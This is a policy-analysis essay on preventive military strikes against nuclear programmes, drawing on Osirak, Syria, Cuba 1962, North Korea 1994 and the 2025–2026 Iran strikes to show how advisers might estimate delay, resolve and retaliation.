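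Reiter answers that Iraq did start a secret reactor project in 1985, but that it never got beyond theoretical studies. Iraq had planned to build the reactor partly with equipment salvaged from Osirak. He also points to problems that bombing Osirak could not have affected. In 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not worked out how to make the explosive lenses that compress the core, or how to make a weapon small enough for a plane or missile. If those steps were the slowest, the raid may have delayed the supply of bomb material without delaying the bomb.

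Thirty years after the raid, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*. She agrees with Tamsett that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route, but she also concludes that it triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, and that a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. She describes political support for a weapon before the raid as "inconsistent at best" (quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*). In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how, which it could have used later in a better reactor beyond the inspectors' reach.

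Much of this evidence comes from people with reputations to protect. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi physicist, wrote that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, which would mean a weapons programme existed before the raid. But Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to think Hamza exaggerated. Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, said the weapons programme began only after the raid, and Reiter thinks he probably overstated the point.

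There is better evidence that the raid strengthened Iraq's commitment to getting a bomb than that it caused a long delay. But not all of the programme's growth was a reaction to Israel. Iraq was at war with Iran from September 1980, and Reiter notes that the Iranian revolution had already made Saddam keener on a bomb. Nobody knows how much Iraq would have spent without the raid, or how soon it would have made the programme secret.

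The raid's reputation also depends heavily on when Saddam invaded Kuwait. Had he waited until 1995, he might have had two bombs, and few people would now call Osirak a success. *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program* (Eisenstadt 2025), written before that year's strikes on Iran, uses this point to argue for delay. It suggests that gaining a few years gives unforeseeable events time to end a weapons programme, as the Gulf War did in Iraq and the civil war did in Syria after Israel bombed a reactor there in 2007.

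The Gulf War also revealed a drawback of the raid. The American-led coalition made nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical sites. *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter, 2006) reports that the attacks generally hit their targets but left most of the nuclear programme intact because the planners did not know where it was. Reiter attributes that ignorance directly to Saddam's decision to disperse the programme after 1981. UN inspectors found and destroyed most of what survived.

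### The wider record

After the Syrian raid, Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps began a study of such cases. As they explained on the website Good Authority, they listed every strike on nuclear facilities since 1941, in wartime or peacetime, and every known case in which a government seriously considered a strike but held back.

Nuclear programmes have rarely been attacked. Fuhrmann counts attacks on more than a dozen occasions, most of them during wars already under way. The abandoned plans include an Indian strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, which Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved and then called off at the last minute, and a Soviet proposal in the 1970s for a joint attack with the United States on South Africa. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites, with options ranging from Taiwanese saboteurs to tactical nuclear weapons.

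*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) uses the cases from 1941 to 2000 to test what makes a government attack another country's nuclear programme or consider doing so. Governments were more likely to do either if they had a past violent conflict with the target, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them.

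If that is right, governments decide whether to attack mainly by how much they fear the weapon, and give little weight to harmful second-order effects. Some cases suggest otherwise. India held back partly because its officials expected the world to condemn them, and President George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he refused Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he foresaw "severe blowback". Leaders sometimes give nobler reasons for their caution than the true ones, but a statistical test on so few cases could also miss a real effect of these concerns.

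*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether 16 attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2007 worked. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or because the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the least justification.

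Sixteen cases is a small sample, and the more hopeful finding rests on only a handful of peacetime ones. Each estimate of delay also depends on a guess about what the target would have done without the attack, and informed guesses about Osirak differ widely. Kreps and Fuhrmann's estimate of a modest delay is therefore a reasonable starting point, which an adviser should adjust for the case at hand.

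Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief suggests adjusting the estimate for how close the state is to making its own bomb material. A state with little more than a research reactor may find rebuilding too expensive and may not find a willing supplier. A state that has nearly mastered making the material may either give up or rebuild. One that has already mastered it can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have invested their careers in the project, so an attack may speed it up. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and in 2011 she put Iran in the last group.

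### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues against such attacks in general by describing a "preventive war paradox", in which an attack that succeeds on the battlefield leaves the attacker less secure because the hostility it creates outlasts the damage. His main evidence in *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (2016) comes from Bismarck's Germany. In 1875 General Helmuth von Moltke urged an attack on France, which was recovering quickly from its defeat by Germany. He calculated that France would be ready for revenge by 1877, and that Germany would lose 100,000 more soldiers in the later war. Bismarck shared his fear of France and did not question his calculations, but refused because he expected a victory to unite Russia, Austria and Britain against Germany.

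Bismarck had some evidence for this forecast. Talk of war alone had led the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, to have his foreign secretary explore an alliance with Russia. Other governments' reactions to a threat are one of the few early signs an adviser can get of how they would react to an attack.

Colonel Patrick Sullivan, who directs the Modern War Institute at West Point, applied the paradox to Osirak and Iran before the June strikes. He called Osirak an operational success but a strategic failure, since it drew condemnation even from the United States and pushed Saddam towards a weapon. He thought an attack on Iran during negotiations would do the same political damage, because the talks would be evidence that other options remained. He did not rule out an attack, accepting that a safe moment may never come, but he asked governments to consider the long-term consequences before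 choosing when to strike.

Iran was also a much harder target than Iraq had been. Eisenstadt counted more than half a dozen main sites, some of them possibly too deep for existing bombs. In March 2025 he estimated that Iran had enough enriched uranium for about twenty bombs. A strike that destroyed 90% of it could still leave enough for two or three. He thought Iraq and Syria, which had each depended on a single reactor, would have needed at least five to seven years to replace it or find another route. Iran could restore a significant enrichment capacity in one or two years, since a small secret plant might need only a few hundred advanced centrifuges, and it could take less time if machines and uranium survived.

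Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, in the twelve-day war. Eisenstadt (2025) wrote in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* that the extent of the damage was still unclear three months later, but he defended the strikes as a gamble that had upset a dangerous status quo. Iran had been accumulating highly enriched uranium, resuming weapons-related research and working to expand its missile force. He accepted that the strikes might strengthen Iranians who wanted a bomb. They might also help those who preferred hedging, or keeping the option to build a bomb without building one, because Iran would take a great risk by trying to finish a weapon while its programme was full of Israeli spies and open to bombing.

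Eisenstadt and the defenders of the paradox differ mainly over how vulnerability affects a target. Silverstone expects it to push the target towards arming. Eisenstadt thinks it can also deter, provided that the attacker can strike again and offers a deal that makes restraint worthwhile. Iran's history supports both views. It abandoned a crash weapons programme some time after 2003, when an opposition group had exposed it and the invasion of Iraq had made Iranian leaders fear that they were next. But it escalated after each major act of sabotage in 2020 and 2021. It raised its enrichment level to 20% after the killing of its chief nuclear scientist, and to 60%, closer to weapons grade, after an explosion at its Natanz plant. After a drone attack on a centrifuge factory, it refused to repair the IAEA's cameras and moved the work underground.

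Eisenstadt suspects that the sabotage backfired because Israel was unwilling to support it with military force. The June strikes supplied that force, but another war on Iran began in February 2026. Nobody will now learn how long Iran would have taken to rebuild or whether it would have chosen to hedge.

### A procedure for estimating r

An adviser can combine delay and resolve in one formula. Let d be the delay in years. Let h be the chance, in any one year, that something ends the danger, such as a settlement or a new government. Let k be the factor by which the attack changes the chance that the target will try to finish the weapon, so that k is 1.2 if the chance rises from 50% to 60%. Then

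r = 1 − k × (1 − h)^d

Each extra year gives the programme another chance to end before the weapon is ready, but a k above 1 works against the attacker. The table shows r when h is 5%.

| Delay | Resolve unchanged (k = 1) | Chance of trying rises from 50% to 60% | Rises from 50% to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | −8% | −26% |
| 5 years | 23% | 7% | −8% |
| 10 years | 40% | 28% | 16% |

A negative number means the attack makes the weapon more likely. Even a modest rise in resolve is enough to make the number negative if the delay is two years, roughly what Eisenstadt expected for a determined Iran. The formula also shows why he insists on a plan for the time gained. If resolve stays the same and diplomacy during a five-year delay raises h from 5% to 10%, r rises from 23% to 41%, about as much as if the attack had delayed the programme by another five years.

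To estimate the delay, the adviser should list the steps that remain before the target has a usable weapon and find the slowest one. If making the fissile material would take five years and designing the weapon eight, and both can proceed at the same time, an attack that delays the material by three years does not delay the weapon. A single essential site and a foreign supplier that will not replace it suggest a long delay, as when France did not rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor after Israel bombed it in 1981. Dispersed sites, domestically made equipment and any uranium that nobody can account for suggest a short delay.

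Wrecked buildings are poor evidence that an attack has stopped a weapons programme. American surveys of wartime Germany found that machine tools buried under tons of rubble often worked again after some repair, and that plants the bombers had knocked out completely were producing again within weeks. Centrifuges are more delicate, but an attacker still has to find them. Any estimate of the delay should be a range, because it is uncertain when the programme would have produced a weapon without the attack. In July 1949 the CIA expected no Soviet bomb before mid-1951, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

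To estimate the change in resolve, the adviser should ask who in the target government wanted the weapon before the attack, who opposed it, and which of them the attack would help. After the attack, the best signs are decisions that require some sacrifice from the target. Raising the programme's budget, rehabilitating a scientist, enriching uranium to a higher level or digging new tunnels suggests more resolve, while accepting wider inspections or giving up uranium suggests less.

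The adviser should write these signs down before the attack and set a date for checking them, because afterwards everyone involved will be tempted to treat quiet as success. Some signs will also be harder to see by then. If the target expels its inspectors, outsiders lose their best source. Inspectors who stay can also give a misleading picture, because they would find a bombed site equally quiet whether the target had abandoned the programme or moved it elsewhere. After 1981 Iraq appeared restrained because it stayed in the treaty and let inspectors in, but this was part of its deception.

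## Estimating retaliation and escalation

Iraq responded to the Osirak raid by rebuilding in secret, but a target can also retaliate. Retaliation counts toward S, the expected second-order cost in the decision rule, and may be the largest part of it in a military attack. To estimate the harm from retaliation, an adviser has to predict what a few people will decide within hours or days, while they are afraid, short of information and possibly wrong about what the attacker wants.

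### Working out an opponent's reply

An opponent's capabilities limit how it can retaliate. Analysts can count guns and missiles in satellite images, but they also have to consider replies far from the target. In 1962 the Soviet Union could not have won a war around Cuba, but it could have cut off West Berlin, which was surrounded by East Germany. Retaliation can also be economic, like Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

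Forecasting retaliation requires judging what an adversary is likely to do, as well as what it could do. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the US government's joint intelligence estimates, warned in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) against the "worst case" estimate, which collects the most damaging things an adversary could do and assumes that it may do them all. He thought that readers of such estimates either stop paying attention or become frightened and make a drastically wrong decision.

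Whether an opponent uses its weapons depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government believes a raid on its reactor is an isolated strike. It puts its chance of surviving the year at 90% if it does nothing and 40% if it fires missiles at the attacker's cities, so it holds back. If it instead believes the raid is the start of an invasion, it puts its chance at 5% if it does nothing and 15% if it fires everything in the hope of shocking the attacker into stopping, so it fires. An opponent that expects to be destroyed has little reason for restraint, because the attacker has nothing worse left to threaten.

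An opponent's response depends heavily on what it believes the attacker is trying to do, which it has to guess from what it can see. Planes on their way to bomb a reactor look much like planes clearing the way for an invasion. An attacker with limited aims can easily forget that others don't know they are limited.

Retaliation may also depend on people other than the target's leaders. A raid that kills a third country's soldiers gives that country its own reason to respond. Local commanders may be able to act without orders, or may lose contact with their superiors.

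Officials often predict how an adversary will retaliate by imagining what they would do themselves. Intelligence trainers call this mirror imaging, and the American forecasts about Cuba in 1962 are a standard example.

### The September estimate on Cuba

In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships were carrying large quantities of arms to Cuba. Its communist leader, Fidel Castro, had defeated an American-backed invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs the year before. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies jointly judged, in an estimate later published as the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that the arms were there to protect Castro. They judged that installing nuclear missiles would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and thought a submarine base was more likely. Soviet leaders had already approved the missiles in June.

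The analysts wrote that Soviet leaders "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke an American attack, and concluded from this that the Soviet Union would not build one. Kent explained that his staff had considered the Soviet Union's caution in earlier crises and Americans' anger about Cuba, which they assumed Soviet leaders knew about. They had little direct evidence to the contrary. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed the previous months' reports and found eight that pointed to strategic missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these, at most, should have made analysts stop and think, and none had arrived by 19 September.

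Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, blames the assumption about American anger, which nobody seems to have tested. He says the analysts imagined the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as a Russian-speaking Western rational actor. Kent later speculated that Khrushchev had thought the United States was going soft. Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says that Khrushchev saw it as aggressive and feared an invasion of Cuba. Khrushchev expected that the Americans would not dare to attack once the missiles were ready to fire.

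If the Soviet Union's motive was to deter an American attack on Cuba, the analysts had identified it, but Kent admits that they did not ask whether Soviet leaders might think long-range missiles would be a better deterrent. Kent's defence is still partly fair, since Khrushchev misjudged how the United States would react. But the estimate would have been more useful with a sentence stating that its conclusion held only if Khrushchev expected the United States to attack a missile base.

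John McCone, the director of the CIA, did expect missiles, and said so to senior officials on 10 August. He had no firm evidence, and we can't infer much about his forecasting skill from one correct hunch. Most officials shared the analysts' view. After a spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told President Kennedy that none of them had really believed the Soviets would go so far, according to the JFK Library's transcript.

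### The air strike and the blockade

According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), Kennedy's advisers had prepared two plans by 20 October. One was a surprise air strike on the missiles, and in some versions also on Soviet bombers and airfields. The other was a naval blockade to keep out more missiles, followed by negotiation over those already there. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would soon hide them. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, replied that a strike would destroy at most two-thirds of them, and that the rest might still be fired.

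The choice depended largely on how the Soviet Union would respond to each plan, and the advisers disagreed widely. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) reproduces Kennedy's argument with the military chiefs on 19 October. *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* (McCone, 1962) records the opinion of Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow. The CIA issued a new joint estimate on 20 October.

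| Who | Expected Soviet reply to an air strike | Expected Soviet reply to a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| General Curtis LeMay, head of the air force | None, if the United States made clear it would fight for Berlin | Air attacks, then a drift into war |
| General Taylor | Something to save face, but limited | Little change; force would be needed later at higher cost |
| President Kennedy | A move on Berlin, perhaps by force | Reprisals, possibly a blockade of Berlin |
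| McNamara | A very major response that could lead to general war | Political measures, without force |
| Thompson | Possible nuclear war, if Soviet soldiers died | Escalation, though he still preferred it |
| Joint intelligence estimate | Pressure to hit back, most likely in Berlin | Political pressure, and probably harassment of Berlin at some stage |

LeMay argued from precedent, saying that the Soviet Union had backed off when American marines landed in Lebanon in 1958. But nobody had opposed that landing, and no Soviet soldiers had died in it. Kennedy considered Khrushchev's position instead. He thought that after everything the Soviet leaders had said, they could no more let the Americans destroy their missiles in Cuba and kill many Russians without responding than he could ignore the missiles. Kennedy's method was better because it started from what had changed for the other side,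 but it could also have misled him if Khrushchev had cared less about prestige than Kennedy did.

In *Soviet Reactions to Certain U.S. Courses of Action on Cuba*, an estimate of 19 October 1962 reprinted by Teaching American History, intelligence analysts noted that Moscow had no public treaty with Cuba and had never admitted having bases there. It could therefore avoid responding to an attack by treating it as someone else's conflict. The analysts did not believe that Soviet leaders would start a general war on purpose, but they recognised "the possibility" that a miscalculation could lead to one. That wording is too vague to help a president much. If he thinks a strike would remove a few percentage points of risk, he needs to know whether the chance of general war is closer to one in a thousand or one in ten.

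The blockade had an advantage whichever of these forecasts was right. It gave Khrushchev a chance to respond before Americans killed any Soviet soldiers. Kennedy expected to know within a day or two whether work on the missiles had stopped, and he could then decide what to do next. He chose the blockade and kept preparing the strike. On 25 October Soviet ships carrying missile equipment turned back. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

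### What the advisers did not know

On 20 October McNamara told the council that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. Soviet military reports published by the National Security Archive (2013) put the actual number at almost 43,000. McCone said at the same meeting that he did not know whether any nuclear warheads had arrived. The joint estimate advised the president to assume that the missiles would have them, which was sound because warheads for the medium-range missiles had landed on 4 October.

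Nobody in Washington knew that the Soviet force also had 98 smaller nuclear warheads for use on or near the battlefield. Eighty were for cruise missiles, twelve were for short-range rockets called Lunas, and six were bombs for aircraft. American analysts saw Luna launchers in photographs on 25 October, but the Luna could carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and planners discounted the nuclear possibility. The Americans mistook the cruise missiles for ordinary coastal defences. In an invasion, those missiles would probably have hit the American naval base at Guantánamo.

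The main danger was what would have followed an air strike. According to McCone's record in the CIA's collection, everyone at a meeting with Kennedy on 21 October agreed that military action must include the invasion and occupation of Cuba. The previous day's joint estimate had offered a reason to prefer invasion. It judged, without great confidence, that a fast, successful invasion was somewhat less likely than a limited strike to provoke Soviet retaliation elsewhere in the world. Even if that was right, an invasion was the action most likely to lead to the use of nuclear weapons in Cuba itself.

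How likely Soviet forces in Cuba were to use nuclear weapons against an American invasion depends on who could give the order. In September 1962 the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order allowing the commander in Cuba to use tactical nuclear weapons if he came under attack and could not reach Moscow. The minister never signed it, but General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said that commanders had received the same permission orally. On 22 October Moscow cabled the commander to prepare to repel an invasion without nuclear weapons, and on 27 October it cabled again to forbid their use without its orders. The National Security Archive concludes that an American landing would almost certainly have met nuclear fire. That seems too confident, given the two cables. But the second cable also suggests that Soviet leaders feared someone might fire without permission, and a commander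 who had lost contact with Moscow while his troops were dying might well have done so.

The Cubans had less reason to hold back. Castro told a 1992 conference in Havana that he would have approved the use of the short-range weapons if the Americans had attacked (Los Angeles Times, 1992), though he had no authority over them. In November 1962 the Cuban leaders' professed willingness to "die beautifully" startled the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan. He came to think they were too unpredictable to be given nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union shipped the last warheads home on 1 December.

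The Americans also overestimated the Soviet planners' cunning. On 20 October Taylor could not explain why Soviet bombers stood in neat rows on open airfields, and Rusk wondered whether they were decoys meant to lure the United States into a trap. Carelessness is a more likely explanation. Soviet commanders complained in their reports of poor reconnaissance, poor camouflage and ignorance of local conditions. According to the Wilson Center, the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, using files Russia declassified in 2022, also conclude that the operation was not meticulously planned.

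Measured by the four questions, the Americans did well on Berlin. Analysts foresaw a Soviet move there, Kennedy believed them, and he planned for it by choosing the option that seemed less likely to provoke one. It is harder to grade how well they judged the likelihood of a move. Analysts had thought the Soviet Union would probably move against Berlin at some stage during a blockade, and it did not, but no strike took place to test the rest of the forecast. On nuclear war in Cuba the Americans failed at the start. Planners had considered that the defenders might use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. The Pentagon estimated 18,500 American casualties in an invasion and added that losses would be heavy if such weapons were used. But planners thought this unlikely only because they had not seen the warheads.

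Kennedy avoided the worst outcome without knowing it was possible, through both luck and caution. McNamara had objected to the strike partly because the United States would "lose control of the situation", and this vague warning covered the unknown warheads better than any specific forecast did.

### North Korea, 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. Defense Secretary William Perry had the Pentagon prepare an air attack on the site. Perry and his former assistant secretary Ashton Carter wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2002 that they had been confident of destroying the reactor without spreading radioactivity, but had also expected that North Korea might well respond by attacking the South.

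The journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* reports that President Clinton was told in a briefing that month that military planners expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days of a war. The figures left out civilians, millions of whom lived within range of North Korean artillery.

These casualty figures describe the size of a war once it has begun, but an adviser weighing the strike also needed to know how likely bombing one reactor was to start one. North Korean leaders would probably have lost a full war, and their power with it, which gave them a reason not to retaliate. But they might have taken the strike for the start of an invasion, and then they would have had no reason to wait.

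Perry recommended sanctions instead, and reinforcements for the American troops in the South in case North Korea reacted violently. Sending reinforcements was also risky, because North Korea had watched the American build-up before the 1991 Gulf War and might attack before more troops arrived. On 16 June, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing how many troops to send, former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, was willing to freeze the programme. In October the United States and North Korea signed an agreement that shut the reactor down in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to making bombs.

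Nobody can say whether the forecast of war was right because, as with other attacks that governments called off, there was no response to observe. The collapse of the agreement after 2002 and North Korea's 2006 bomb test are evidence about the consequences of waiting, but not about what North Korean gunners would have done in 1994. A reviewer can check only the parts of the forecast that did not depend on a strike, such as the number of guns in range of Seoul and whether North Korean commanders had orders to use them.

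### Syria, 2007

The strike on Syria took place, so some of the forecasts about it can be checked. In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs of a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. American analysts agreed that it was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could find no plant for extracting plutonium. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush feared severe blowback and proposed exposing it and pressing Syria through diplomacy. His secretaries of state and defense, Condoleezza Rice and Robert Gates, also feared a wider war, a year after Israel had fought Hezbollah in Lebanon.

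Israeli officials thought the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, would respond mainly to humiliation. Elliott Abrams, who worked on the Middle East in Bush's White House, described their theory in *Commentary* in 2013. If Israel and the United States talked about the raid, Assad might feel forced to retaliate, but if everyone kept quiet, he could pretend nothing had happened. Each day of silence would then make it harder for him to change his mind.

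Israeli aircraft destroyed the Syrian reactor on the night of 5 September 2007, and the Israeli government said nothing. Syria announced that its air defences had driven off Israeli planes, which had dropped some munitions on uninhabited land. It then cleared the site and put up a new building there. Syria did not retaliate. The United States published its evidence in April 2008, and Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018.

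By the four questions, the Israelis judged this case well. They had identified the retaliation they feared and what might provoke it, the prime minister believed the assessment, and the plan gave Assad a way to avoid retaliating. They also had good reason to expect him to take it, since a public complaint would have raised questions about what Israel had bombed.

Luck also helped Israel avoid retaliation. The secret leaked within days, and in the same month the Israeli opposition leader, Benjamin Netanyahu, said on television that he had backed the operation, which Assad could have treated as an admission. The reactor also stood alone in the desert, so the raid left few witnesses and few deaths for his government to explain.

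One peaceful outcome can't show whether an estimate of the risk was good or lucky. If, again with invented numbers, the Israelis had put the chance of war at 10% and the Americans at 40%, peace would have been 90% likely on the Israeli view and 60% likely on the American one, so it would favour the Israeli view by a factor of only 1.5. The two governments were also partly judging different actions. Bush was considering an American attack that he would have had to explain in public, and Assad might have retaliated against that. The raid is good evidence that silence can help a weaker opponent with something to hide avoid retaliating, but much weaker evidence about an opponent whose public has already seen the damage.

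### Drawing the tree

In the Cuban missile crisis, each side could see what the other did before it moved again, so an adviser can map such an exchange as a tree in which each branch is a possible move that leads to the moves that might follow. The method works badly when both sides have to act at once without seeing each other's moves.

1. Describe the action as the opponent will see it, including what it cannot know about the attacker's intentions.
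2. List the opponent's replies. Include no reply at all, a reply somewhere else, and one branch for something nobody has thought of.
3. After each reply, write down what the attacker's own leaders would probably do next, given the pressure they would be under.
4. Give each branch a probability, assuming that events have got that far, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Then work out S as before, treating each path as one possible reaction.
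5. Find the path that adds most to S, and ask what could make it less likely.

In the earlier example, the danger would cost 1,000 units and acting was justified only if S was below 20. Suppose the opponent has a 60% chance of not replying, a 35% chance of a limited reply such as rocket fire, and a 5% chance of going straight to war. After a limited reply, the attacker has an 80% chance of not responding and a 20% chance of hitting back, which leads to war. The limited reply costs 10 units and the war costs 200.

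| Path | Probability | Cost | Adds to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Limited reply, attacker stops | 28% | 10 | 2.8 |
| Limited reply, attacker hits back, war | 7% | 200 | 14 |
| Immediate war | 5% | 200 | 10 |

S is 26.8, so the government should not act. An adviser who stopped at the opponent's first reply would have counted only 3.5 for the rocket fire and 10 for immediate war, a total of 13.5, and the attack would have looked worthwhile. More than half of S comes from the attacker's own second move. McNamara reasoned the same way in 1962, without numbers, when he warned that an air strike would probably lead to an invasion.

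Two changes to the tree could make the attack worthwhile. If the leader can credibly promise not to hit back after a limited reply, cutting the chance of doing so from 20% to 5%, S drops to about 17. An adviser should doubt such promises, since leaders make them before their own citizens have died. Offering the opponent a way to stay silent, as Israel did, might move 15 percentage points of probability from a limited reply to none. That would lower S to 19.6, barely enough to justify the attack.

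The branch for the unknown can outweigh these adjustments. If there is even a 1% chance of retaliation as harmful as the danger itself, such as a strike with an undetected nuclear weapon, S rises by 10, and neither adjustment is enough to justify the attack. The adviser can't calculate that probability, but can ask how much of the opponent's territory and command system analysts have never observed, and how often they have been surprised there before.

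Someone who had no part in the plan should fill in the opponent's branches. Kent doubted that a group told to think like the enemy would do so, and whether anyone listens to the group depends partly on how advisers are organised. But the exercise at least produces a written list of assumptions about the opponent. In September 1962, that list would have included the assumption that mattered, that Khrushchev knew how the Americans would react.

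## Checking warnings against events: the war on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf through which about a fifth of the world's oil used to pass. American officials had warned President Trump of most of this. Because the attack took place, a reviewer can compare the warnings with events. But the war has not ended, and much of what the public knows about the decision comes from officials who spoke anonymously once the war was going badly.

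### The decision

The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on interviews that two New York Times reporters conducted for a book. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spent an hour in the White House Situation Room arguing for a joint attack. He and his team said that the two countries could destroy Iran's ballistic missile programme in a few weeks. They added that the government would then be too weak to close the strait, and that there was minimal chance of Iran attacking American interests in neighbouring countries. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, expected street protests to resume and thought heavy bombing could help the opposition overthrow the government. Trump replied that this sounded good to him.

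When the Americans asked about risks, Netanyahu replied that doing nothing was riskier, because delay would give Iran time to build more missiles and put its nuclear programme out of reach. This is the "better now than later" logic of preventive war, although the administration has also described the attack as pre-empting an Iranian missile strike. Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, rejected that description when he resigned in March, writing that Iran had posed no imminent threat.

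American analysts worked overnight on the Israeli plan and divided it into four aims. They judged that the United States could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but that a popular uprising and a new secular government were unrealistic. On 12 February John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, told Trump that the regime-change scenarios were "farcical". According to Vesti.bg's Bulgarian summary of the same reporting, *6 неразказани истини за войната на Тръмп срещу Иран*, Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem". He was still interested in the first two aims.

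About a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, finished a classified report on what an attack would do to Iran's government. Price and Jalonick (2026), in *U.S. intel assessment*, reported that the council had concluded that neither limited air strikes nor a long campaign was likely to put a new government in power, even if the strikes killed the current leaders. The council expected the establishment to stay in power and saw no opposition group ready to take over. The White House would not say whether Trump had received the report, according to The Times of Israel.

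### Who warned of what

Days before the attack, Trump asked Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, whether he should go ahead. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on her answer. She warned that killing Khamenei could produce a harder-line government more interested in nuclear weapons, and that Iran might quickly close the Strait of Hormuz. She also expected attacks on American forces and allies, which would make partners doubt American reliability.

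Senior officers warned of American casualties, strained weapons stockpiles and an overstretched military, according to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), which draws on the same report. According to an earlier Journal report, summarised in The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Humiliating War Miscalculation Exposed*, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeatedly told Trump that Iran would probably disrupt the strait with missiles and drones. Trump told his team that Iran would probably give in before closing the strait, and that the military could handle a closure if it came.

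Vice President JD Vance wanted to try negotiation first. He argued that a deal carried some risk but would bring smaller losses than a war, that sanctions were already hurting Iran, and that failed talks would give Trump more legitimacy for a swift and overwhelming attack. In terms of the decision rule, he wanted to delay the decision. Netanyahu disagreed because he expected a later attack to bring greater losses and achieve less.

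Vance also warned that Iran's retaliation might be disproportionate and unpredictable because its government would be fighting for survival. When he could not prevent the attack, he urged Trump to use overwhelming force and finish quickly. The Indian Express' *Inside Trump's road to war* reports that Vance finally told Trump he would support the decision.

The other advisers did less to stop the war. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, preferred sanctions but did not press the point, and military leaders described the risks without making a firm recommendation. Caine and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, also told Trump several times that they could manage any complications. Caine warned that Iran would probably disrupt the strait, but these assurances gave Trump a reason to disregard the warning.

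### How far to trust the accounts

Officials who speak anonymously about a war that has gone badly have a strong incentive to recall having had doubts, so each warning needs to be checked separately. The best-documented warning is the intelligence council's forecast that Iran's government would survive. The forecast was in a written report finished before the war, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried the Washington Post's account of it on 7 March, the day before Iran's clerics chose a new leader. The sources therefore had little time to change their story to fit the outcome.

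The warning about the strait is almost as well supported. Three weeks into the war, Gabbard told a Senate committee that the intelligence agencies had long assessed that Iran would probably "hold the Strait of Hormuz hostage". The Daily Beast's *Gabbard Cornered on Intel Warning to Trump Before He Went to War* reports that the agencies had told the committee a year earlier that Iran could disrupt shipping there. Gabbard avoided saying what she had told Trump in person.

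Gabbard's private warnings about Khamenei's successor and the doubts of allies have weaker support, because they come from anonymous accounts published in August, after she had left office. She attributed her resignation in May to her husband's health, but a source told Reuters that the White House had forced her out over her opposition to the war, according to Shorouk News. If so, her allies have a motive to publicise her foresight. That motive does not make the story false, but the several newspapers that carried it were retelling one Journal article, so they count as a single source.

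Warnings that came true are also more likely to leak, since an official who predicted a disaster that never happened has no reason to tell a reporter about it. The published record may therefore make the government's analysts look better at forecasting than they were.

### What the planners prepared for

Reports differ on whether the government was ready for the closure. Business Standard describes years of American war games in which Iran responded to a major attack by closing the strait. Dennis Ross, a former Obama adviser, recalled that the players considered the strait first "every single time". In mid-February 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force that protects the regime, held a live-fire exercise called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz".

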